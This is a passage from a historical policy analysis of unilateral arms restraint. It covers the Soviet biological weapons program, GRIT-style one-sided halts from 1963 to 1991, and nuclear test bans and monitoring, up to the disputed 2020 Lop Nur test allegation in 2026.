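A simpler explanation is that the leadership saw a chance to gain a weapon its rivals lacked and thought it would not be caught. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among the reasons for approving it. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the signing of the convention as cynical deception. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, is supposed to have told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would pursue détente to get Western credits and technology while continuing "massive military programs".

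This explanation and the lobbying one can both be true. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were promoting a program, and a ban without inspectors made it easier to approve. The Politburo also left most military decisions to the generals, who tended to copy any new American technology. No document yet shows a Soviet leader arguing that the program should grow *because* the Americans had stopped.

### What the Soviet Union gained

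The program produced surprisingly few military results for its size. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Nearly twenty years of genetic engineering had produced new agents in the laboratory, but the stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains that the older program could have supplied.

The Soviet military had also designed the weapons for medium-range aircraft, which could not reach the most obvious target, the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Some accounts describe intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had any. That leaves Western Europe and China as possible targets. Several former scientists told the two historians that China was the intended target because its army could draw on a large population, but they were repeating what military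 colleagues had said.

Nobody outside Russia has seen a plan for using the weapons. Zilinskas examines five kinds of war that the General Staff considered and finds possible uses in three, including attacks on the survivors of a nuclear exchange. He acknowledges that this is conjecture. Secrecy also limited the weapons' military value, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. The only benefit left was surprise.

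Surprise might have been a great advantage in a European war. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. But they could have responded with nuclear weapons, and Soviet planners would have had to assume that they might.

Some of the program's harm fell on the Soviet public, especially at Sverdlovsk. Soviet biologists benefited most clearly, because the program gave them institutes and equipment and revived a field of science after the Lysenko years.

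### What the United States lost by stopping

The Soviet Union broke its promise on a scale no other case here matches, and by the 1980s it had a biological arsenal while the United States had none. It is harder to say how much of that gap resulted from Nixon's decision.

The Soviet expansion probably did not depend on Nixon's decision to end the American program, since the old Soviet program, the 1967 decree and the biologists' ambitions all existed independently of it. If the American laboratories had stayed open, Ovchinnikov could have argued for expansion more easily by pointing to a real threat instead of an invented one. Soviet scientists would also have had more to copy. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American program before 1969, and that American officials had been careless about publishing technical details.

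The other half of the gap, the missing American arsenal, resulted entirely from Nixon's decision to give it up. In that limited sense the Soviet Union did exploit American restraint. The loss mattered only if American germ weapons would have deterred Soviet ones better than nuclear weapons did. American officials had thought in 1969 that germ weapons would add little, and the Soviet stockpile does not obviously prove them wrong, since it had no clear use either.

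Dodge and Hochberg argue that a country that honors a ban stops learning about the banned weapon, and the Soviet case partly supports them. The United States gave up offensive research just as biology was changing, and it badly underestimated what the Soviets were doing with the new techniques. But research in an American weapons laboratory could only have shown what was possible, not how many institutes Biopreparat had or which of them were making vaccines. Washington learned that from Pasechnik and Alibek.

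The gap in defense was the one most likely to have led to deaths. The convention allowed every NATO country to stock vaccines, masks and detectors throughout those years, and Nixon's order had explicitly kept defensive research going. More defensive work would have reduced the value of a Soviet surprise attack without anyone having to prove that the Soviet Union was cheating.

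## One-sided halts that rivals answered or ignored

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more cautious way of going first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

### Osgood's small steps

Under GRIT, one side announces a small concession, carries it out, and invites its rival to do something comparable. Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) that the concession has to be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the side making it. Osgood advised against asking for a particular reply, because a suspicious rival would probably consider any specific demand excessive.

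Suppose Arden pulls one missile battery back from Brell's border. If Brell replies by inviting Arden's observers to its next military exercise, Arden might pull back three more batteries. If Brell instead moves troops forward, Arden reinforces its garrison by a similar number and leaves its offer open.

If Brell does nothing, Arden keeps making small concessions for a while. Osgood wanted GRIT's initiatives to last "over a considerable time period, regardless of immediate reciprocation", according to the rules quoted in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), although people sometimes describe GRIT as a plan to continue only if the rival responds. Brell could dismiss one gesture as a trick more easily than a series. Arden takes bigger risks only after Brell replies.

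An open-ended halt gives up a whole activity and puts the state at a greater disadvantage each month that its rival continues. GRIT limits the loss a state suffers if its rival exploits it, which was Jervis's main worry, while giving the rival some evidence of good intentions. However, a concession small enough to be safe may not convince anyone.

### Kennedy's halt of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that this was no substitute for a treaty (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*). Bunn describes the promise as a halt to American nuclear testing, but it did not cover underground tests, which continued.

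The United States gave up very little at first, because it had finished a long atmospheric series the year before and was still planning the next. Seaborg (1963), the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his *Office Diary* that he spent much of the morning of 21 June discussing which devices to explode in 1964.

Kennedy's officials also kept the country ready to resume testing, having seen the consequences of being unprepared in 1961. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records a meeting held eight days after the speech. Officials agreed that preparations for atmospheric tests overseas could continue with "only a small increase in the present low-noise level". They thought improvements to a naval airport would be an adequate cover story for the work on Johnston Island in the Pacific. Kennedy did not want the Soviets to discover anything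 that might spoil the coming negotiations, so officials tentatively ruled out underground tests of 50 kilotons or more before September.

The Soviet response was quick and friendly. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, according to Burr and Montford. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Bunn writes that the Soviets made no announcement about testing but paused their own tests. The pause may not have been complete, because on 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to a summary published by the State Department. An underground test would have broken no Soviet promise, and the Americans still allowed themselves to test underground.

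On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The halt probably improved the mood of the talks, but they would probably have happened without it. In the same speech that announced the halt, Kennedy said the three leaders had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. They had been exchanging secret messages for some time. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate China.

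In the following months each side announced cuts to its military budget and its production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and withdrew some troops from central Europe. The two sides consulted informally beforehand but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who named the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought it stalled that autumn. According to Clinton St. Quarterly's summary of his account, the Soviets began making their own offers. Washington then feared losing control of the process, with West Germany objecting and an election approaching. *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), also by Bunn, points out that Etzioni missed further steps under President Lyndon Johnson.

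*Bold Initiatives* also states that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The events of 1963 fit Osgood's theory rather well, but probably no one in the White House was deliberately applying it.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its bombers off alert, but keep a small number of nuclear bombs in Europe. Gorbachev announced similar cuts a few days later. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed them for newly independent Russia and went somewhat further.

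Neither country signed an agreement or could inspect the other, but the pledges took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes this as the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date.

Bush acted first, but according to the National Security Archive (2016), he was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. The weapons he gave up had also lost much of their purpose, because the United States had kept most of them to stop a Soviet attack in Europe, and the Soviet army was already leaving Eastern Europe.

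Gorbachev had an even stronger reason to agree, because his country was falling apart and nuclear warheads were spread across several of its republics. An American assessment held by the National Security Archive attributed the speed of his reply to Soviet officials' concern about the security of their weapons. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the CIA calculated that his plan would affect almost three quarters of Soviet short-range warheads. The agency doubted that he could carry it out and expected him to ask for American help.

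The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that Russia apparently brought all the Soviet weapons onto its own territory, but that Washington accuses Moscow of not destroying all the warheads it had promised to. According to another Arms Control Association page, the Russian foreign ministry has replied that Russia "practically carried out in full" what it promised. The defense ministry spoke of "dismantling nuclear warheads from ground-based tactical missiles", which, at least in English, could mean taking warheads off missiles without destroying them. The U.S. State Department's compliance reports in 2020 and 2023 still gave the pledges their own section.

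Nobody outside Russia can settle the dispute, because the pledges included no way to check them. Russia still has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. If some of these are warheads it promised to destroy, it gained an advantage by breaking a political commitment. But most of the reciprocal cuts did happen, and the United States would have had little reason to keep thousands of battlefield weapons in Europe even if Gorbachev had not responded.

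### The Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and called on the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, as it had after the Soviet halt of March 1958. Unlike Khrushchev, Gorbachev waited more than 18 months before resuming. Most of the dates below come from *Nuclear explosions*, by Fieldhouse and Norris, in a 1987 yearbook on armaments.

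| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1985 | Stops testing | Continues |
| 15 January 1986 | Extends the halt to the end of March | |
| 13 March 1986 | Will continue after March until the next American test | Tests on 22 March and 10 April |
| 11 April 1986 | Declares itself free to resume | |
| 14 May 1986 | Extends the halt to 6 August | Continues |
| 18 August 1986 | Extends the halt to 1 January 1987 | Continues |
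| 18 December 1986 | Will resume after the first American test of 1987 | |
| February 1987 | Resumes about three weeks after the American test | Tests on 3 February |

In a public statement on 18 December 1986, the Soviet government counted 24 American tests since the halt began, including four that Washington had not announced. The test of 3 February 1987 brought the total to at least 25. The Soviets do not seem to have inflated the number for propaganda, since a secret memorandum to the party's Central Committee on 8 December gave it as 23, and the United States may well have tested again in the ten days before the public statement.

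The United States gave several reasons for continuing to test. American officials said that a halt would be difficult to verify and that they needed to test parts of Reagan's planned missile defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Testing was also necessary to keep nuclear weapons safe, reliable and effective, according to a statement that the Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted in December. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1985) that Reagan wanted to improve verification before discussing new limits and had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada with their own instruments.

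Verification was probably not the decisive objection. If the United States had to keep testing to maintain its weapons and develop new ones, it would have had to refuse even a halt it could monitor perfectly. Fieldhouse and Norris complained that the administration asserted this need without supporting it, saying the details were secret.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* called the halt a propaganda campaign, meant to undermine the American nuclear deterrent so that the larger Soviet conventional forces could dominate Europe. Soviet records partly support the charge of propaganda. The December memorandum, translated in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), focuses on publicity. Its five signatories, who included the defense minister, recommended making the announcement on a Thursday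 because Western media published their fullest analysis of world events at the end of the week.

But the memorandum also shows that the signatories thought holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They wanted to keep the number of tests in 1987 close to the level before the halt, so as not to lose the goodwill they had gained. The Soviet Union ended up testing more often than before. It had carried out nine explosions in the seven months of 1985 before the halt. After it resumed, it carried out 16 in less than seven months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, probably because it was working through a backlog.

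The United States therefore gained test results during the year and a half when the Soviet Union was not testing. It is hard to judge how much this helped, because neither government disclosed what its tests were for and the Soviets could make up some of the loss afterwards.

The halt had more effect on Congress than on the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop all American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviets accepted on-site inspection. The measure never took effect, but in October Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve two test treaties from the 1970s. When the Soviet government announced in December that it would resume testing, a White House spokesman called the decision irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986). In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full-scale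 negotiations on testing.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-monitoring stations near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. American seismologists began installing three of them in early July, and the equipment was running by July 10. American analysts had long been unsure how large Soviet tests were because they knew too little about the local rock, and the stations gave them measurements from the area itself. The Soviet government had refused for decades to let foreign inspectors in, but it accepted these scientists when it had no tests there to hide.

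Unlike Osgood's approach, Gorbachev's called for one specific reply, an American test halt. The Reagan administration did not want to stop testing, and it found the offer no more attractive after Gorbachev repeated it four times.

### The American chemical weapons halt of 1969 to 1987

The Soviet Union took much longer to match the American halt in chemical weapons production. The United States stopped making them in 1969 but kept a stockpile of roughly 30,000 tons, so it could still retaliate. The Soviet Union kept producing them and eventually declared about 40,000 tons, the largest stockpile in the world. Its production broke no treaty, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons but not making them.

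From the 1970s, Soviet chemists also developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The public learned about them in 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the main institute in Moscow, helped expose the program in a newspaper. Russia arrested him but later dropped the case. The secrecy may have given the Soviets an advantage, since NATO could hardly prepare defenses against agents it did not know about.

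The American halt probably did not cause this work. The Soviet chemical program was decades old, and the United States had done nothing to suggest that it would disarm. An American double agent had passed false documents about nerve gas to Soviet intelligence, which may even have encouraged Soviet research. Still, the halt did not visibly slow the Soviet program.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace its aging chemical shells. In 1983 Vice President Bush twice broke a tie in the Senate to fund new ones, but the House refused. Congress approved the funding in 1985, with conditions, and production began in December 1987.

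Gorbachev had announced that April that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. Supporters of the new American shells could argue that the decision to build them had brought this about within two years, after sixteen years of restraint had failed to. The timing fits, but Gorbachev was also making large concessions on missiles that year, so he may have stopped production without the pressure. His announcement also left out secret work on the new nerve agents, which continued. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, and a worldwide treaty followed in 1993. The suspicion has lasted, and Bugos and Masterson (2021) reported in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* that the State Department was accusing Russia, China and Iran of not fully complying with treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

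### Do rivals always exploit one-sided restraint?

Rivals do not always exploit a one-sided halt. After Kennedy halted American atmospheric tests in June 1963, the Soviet Union could have held another atmospheric series that summer, but it signed a test ban treaty instead. In 1991, Gorbachev could have kept all his short-range nuclear weapons while Bush withdrew American ones from Europe, but he pledged cuts of his own.

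Of these four cases, the United States offers the clearest example of exploitation. It kept testing between 1985 and 1987 while the Soviet Union did not, and so gained whatever those tests were worth. It broke no promise by doing so and had no special plan to profit from the Soviet halt. The Soviet Union gained from the chemical halt in much the same way, though it would probably have developed its new agents anyway.

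The record better fits a weaker version of the pessimists' claim, that governments seldom give up something they still want just because a rival has done so. In 1963 both sides had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, and in 1991 both had their own reasons to withdraw short-range weapons. But when their rivals halted, Reagan still wanted to test and the Soviet military still wanted chemical weapons.

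The two successes were also less one-sided than they look. Kennedy set a condition and had already arranged the talks in Moscow, and Bush was responding to Gorbachev's earlier proposals. IAI's *Just GRIT and Bear It* credits both presidents with using Osgood's method to get past mutual hostility, but they may have succeeded largely because they already had some idea of how the Soviets would respond.

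A halt can also attract many countries but not the rival it was meant for. The United States has promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles, because such tests leave debris in orbit. Scores of countries have joined it, but Russia and China had not when Bunn wrote in 2023. According to Cleobury, no government objects to the idea in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative.

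Sometimes the answer comes later. Moscow declared another nuclear test halt in 1991, and the following year the United States stopped testing too.

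## Nuclear test bans that have mostly held since 1963

Those two halts have now lasted more than thirty years. They added to an older agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up exploding nuclear weapons in the open air. None of the three is known to have exploded one there since.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

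The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that sets them off. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

The negotiators left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell the tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

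Tests in the open air did not raise this problem because they scatter debris that aircraft can collect over international waters and give off a flash visible from orbit. The treaty therefore created no inspectors or monitoring agency. In October 1963, a week after it took effect, the United States launched its first Vela satellites, which were designed to detect explosions in space and, in later versions, flashes in the atmosphere. A test deep in space might have escaped notice, but it would have been very expensive, and an underground test could provide the same information.

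The most serious suspected violation dates from 22 September 1979, when a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, of the kind nuclear explosions produce, far south of Africa. Many analysts suspect that Israel tested a weapon, perhaps with help from South Africa. Both countries were parties to the treaty. A White House panel thought the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, but the cause is still disputed.

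### Leaks that neither side pursued

Underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas and dust to the surface. In January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a 140-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk to dig a reservoir, and debris drifted as far as Japan. American cratering experiments in Nevada sent traces of debris into Canada. On a strict reading of the treaty, every leak that crossed a border was a violation.

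The United States asked the Soviet Union to explain the 1965 explosion, learned little from the reply and let the matter rest, partly because it wanted to try digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, which would also release radioactive debris. For most of the next two decades, the two governments handled such cases largely in private. They had no written agreement to do so, but each had as much to lose as the other from a strict reading of the treaty. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration instead publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by venting radioactive debris.

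The leaks gave neither side a military advantage. The treaty seems to have lasted partly because its parties overlooked breaches that did not matter to them.

### The conditions that American commanders set

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions. They wanted a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting foreign tests. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

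The third condition was added because the United States had not been ready to test in 1961. Into the 1970s, it kept a base on Johnston Island and a group of aircraft fitted with instruments ready for atmospheric tests. Nobody can show that this deterred the Soviet Union from leaving the treaty, but it reduced what the Soviets would have gained by leaving suddenly. The first condition did more harm to the treaty's purpose because it committed the United States to testing underground as intensively as ever.

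Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, urged the Senate to reject the 1963 test ban treaty. He thought the Soviets had learned more than the Americans about how nuclear explosions affect missile defences, and that the treaty would keep the United States from catching up. It was plausible that the Soviets had exploited the ban by finishing their experiments before agreeing to it, but this was never tested because the two countries agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

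### Testing that moved or carried on

The treaty mostly moved nuclear testing underground rather than stopping it. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly two thirds of their tests after signing it. The usual tallies for the five older nuclear powers are as follows.

| | Atmosphere, space and water | Underground | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | September 1992 |
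| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | October 1990 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | November 1991 |
| France | 50 | 160 | January 1996 |
| China | 23 | 22 | July 1996 |

Counts of China's nuclear tests differ slightly. *Analysis Of Historical Seismograms Of Central Asia Stations* (2021), a conference abstract based on old Soviet recordings, gives a total of 47 tests, 25 of them underground.

France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty. China exploded its first bomb the following year and kept testing in the atmosphere until October 1980. French and Chinese tests did not violate the treaty or lead the other three nuclear powers to abandon it. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific. France then announced that it would test only underground once its 1974 series was over, and the court ruled that its public statements were legally binding.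 A moratorium is usually only a political promise, but it may become legally binding if a government states it plainly enough.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how the US Senate then left the treaty unapproved amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Much of the suspicion arose because analysts overestimated Soviet yields by using figures from Nevada, where the rock carries shock waves less well than the hard rock under Semipalatinsk. In 1988 each government used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

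### The halts of the 1990s

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. After growing protests, Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991, and Gorbachev declared a one-year halt that October. No other nuclear power had joined the halt he declared in 1985. This time France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the US Congress passed a nine-month halt that autumn against President Bush's wishes. After the halt, the American law allowed up to fifteen more tests, then banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the United States carried out none of the fifteen. Britain had to stop too because it tested in Nevada.

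China tested seven times between October 1993 and July 1996, while the United States and Russia held back. Clinton told his officials to prepare for a possible resumption of American testing but never ordered one. By the definition used here, China did exploit the halt, because it improved its weapons relative to those of two rivals that had stopped testing. But it had not promised to stop, and it would almost certainly have held those tests anyway. France also resumed testing, with six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996, despite furious protests around the Pacific.

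France and China were both finishing their test programs before a permanent ban. France afterwards dismantled its Pacific test site, which made a quick return to testing impossible, and no other nuclear power has gone as far. China announced on the day of its last test that it would observe a moratorium from the next day. *Holding the line* (China Daily, 2026) praised Chinese restraint on the thirtieth anniversary, when American officials were already accusing China of cheating.

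### A comprehensive ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. India blocked it at the conference that negotiated it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it by 158 votes to 3. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported a 179th ratification.

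Those numbers do not bring the treaty into force. It lists 44 countries that had nuclear reactors when negotiators drafted it, and all 44 must ratify. Nine have not:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but never ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing.

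Countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) have some obligations even though it is not yet in force. In September 2016 the five older nuclear powers stated that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", and *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups published by the Arms Control Association, treats not testing as an existing legal duty of every signatory. The main drawback of the delay is that no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Any party could then request a short-notice visit to a suspicious place, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed.

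The ban applies at any yield. The nuclear powers agree that it covers any supercritical reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average, so the reaction grows. They also agree that it allows subcritical experiments, which squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosive but let the reaction die out. The tiny experiments that Los Alamos ran during the halt of 1958 to 1961 would violate the ban.

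Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out announced nuclear tests since July 1996. India had first tested in 1974, underground as the 1963 treaty required, and called the explosion peaceful. It tested again in May 1998, after hiding its preparations from American satellites, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within three weeks. Both countries declared moratoria after these tests. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the 1996 treaty, so none violated it, though North Korea's later tests defied UN Security Council resolutions.

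### How the network hears an explosion

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network on a provisional basis. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were operating in February 2026. Seismometers record ground tremors, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases.

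*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the stages of seismic detection. Software at each station compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and flags a sudden jump in the ratio as a possible signal. Computers in Vienna then search for a single place and time that would explain signals from several stations, and analysts check the result by hand. Some stations are arrays of many sensors, and combining their recordings brings out weaker signals. The gain is at most the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 can detect a signal up to four times weaker than one sensor can.

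Monitors must then determine what caused the tremor. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces stronger shear waves. For a weak event, the difference may be too faint to be reliable. Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground can confirm that the event was a nuclear explosion. A station in northern Canada detected some about two weeks after North Korea's first test.

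The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). It detected all six North Korean tests. The threshold is a rough average, because stations are closer together in some regions than others. At old test sites, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions and sometimes find events of a few tons. Elsewhere they may miss much larger ones. India said it exploded two devices of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and foreign seismologists recorded nothing.

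A country trying to cheat can also muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, as Albert Latter proposed in 1959. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made a test look 70 times smaller, according to a 2012 study by the American National Academies of Sciences that Liang (2026) cites in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a 400-ton explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. But the tester cannot be sure of the factor beforehand, and gas may still escape through cracks.

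### The accusation about June 2020

The United States had for some years suspected China of conducting small nuclear tests. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency spoke in 2019 of preparations for one at the Lop Nur test site in western China, and the State Department complained in a 2020 report that China was blocking data from its monitoring stations.

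On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that some listeners thought he meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

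On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, an American under secretary of state told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used a cavity to hide it. In the speech, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he gave no yield for the alleged 2020 test. Eleven days later, another American official put the alleged test's magnitude at 2.75. Dengler (2026) notes in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* that the known Lop Nur tests ranged from 4.9 to 6.5. Magnitude is logarithmic, so even the smallest of those shook the ground over a hundred times harder than a magnitude 2.75 event would.

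China called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests.

The CTBTO's account changed as the Americans released details. On 6 February Floyd said that the network had detected nothing on the day in question with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February, after the Americans had named a time, Floyd (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time. His coordinates placed them about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak tremors are rough. He said both were far below the network's threshold and that their cause could not be determined from its data.

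NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, also found a signal at 9:18. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one good station recorded it, and earthquakes can produce the same pattern. Ben Dando, who leads this work at NORSAR, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test.

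Other checks have also not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing conclusive in images of the site. Kitov compared the network's data from the three days around the alleged test with recordings of earlier events in the region and found 30 weak events, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry.

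The public evidence is therefore consistent with a Chinese test but does not establish that one took place. American intelligence may have better evidence that it has not released, and it was right about Sverdlovsk long before it had proof. But in 1961 it could not tell whether the Soviets were testing in secret, and they probably were not. If China did test, it broke its own moratorium and its duty as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

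How much a country could learn from such a test depends on its size. According to the National Academies study, explosions under 100 tons can help with safety and simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. A country would learn much less from a test barely above the supercritical line.

DiNanno repeated an older American charge that Russia too has carried out supercritical tests during its moratorium. When the charge surfaced in 2019, a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) responded that every signatory understands the treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, whatever the yield. Russia denies the charge, and the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against China, because the United States has not given a test date that outsiders could check.

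### The position in late 2026

No country has openly resumed testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards nuclear explosions but was still exploring its options. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, again accused China of carrying out such a test (NNSA 2026). In mid-November Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

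In another hopeful development, American and Chinese officials have held early talks about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state report based on Western coverage, adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites. China still refuses any talks that might limit its arsenal.

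Visits could help with the tests that the network misses. In 2023, NNSA head Jill Hruby proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor one another's subcritical experiments. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) describes a detector that might confirm that no nuclear reaction occurred while revealing little about the experiment. An invited visit would make the next accusation easier to check, though it would not show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

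### Fear of detection or lack of need

The long restraint has two main explanations. Governments may have held back because others would notice a test, or the leading powers may have stopped needing tests.

Lack of need to test explains very little of the compliance before 1990. The Americans and Soviets wanted to test so badly that they set off well over a thousand bombs underground, yet they did not test in the atmosphere. Each could be confident that the other was complying, because an open-air test would have been obvious. Public anger about fallout further discouraged cheating. Underground tests also gave both countries most of the information they wanted, and the treaty probably would not have held so well without such a good substitute.

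Lack of need explains much more of the restraint after 1992. The United States had data from over a thousand tests, and it began spending heavily on computer simulation, large lasers and subcritical experiments. It kept to its halt even while China was testing, which suggests it no longer thought tests mattered much. France and China stopped only after finishing their last test series. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that several specialists think a return to full testing would mainly help other countries catch up with the United States. Wolfgang Panofsky's panel reasoned similarly in 1961.

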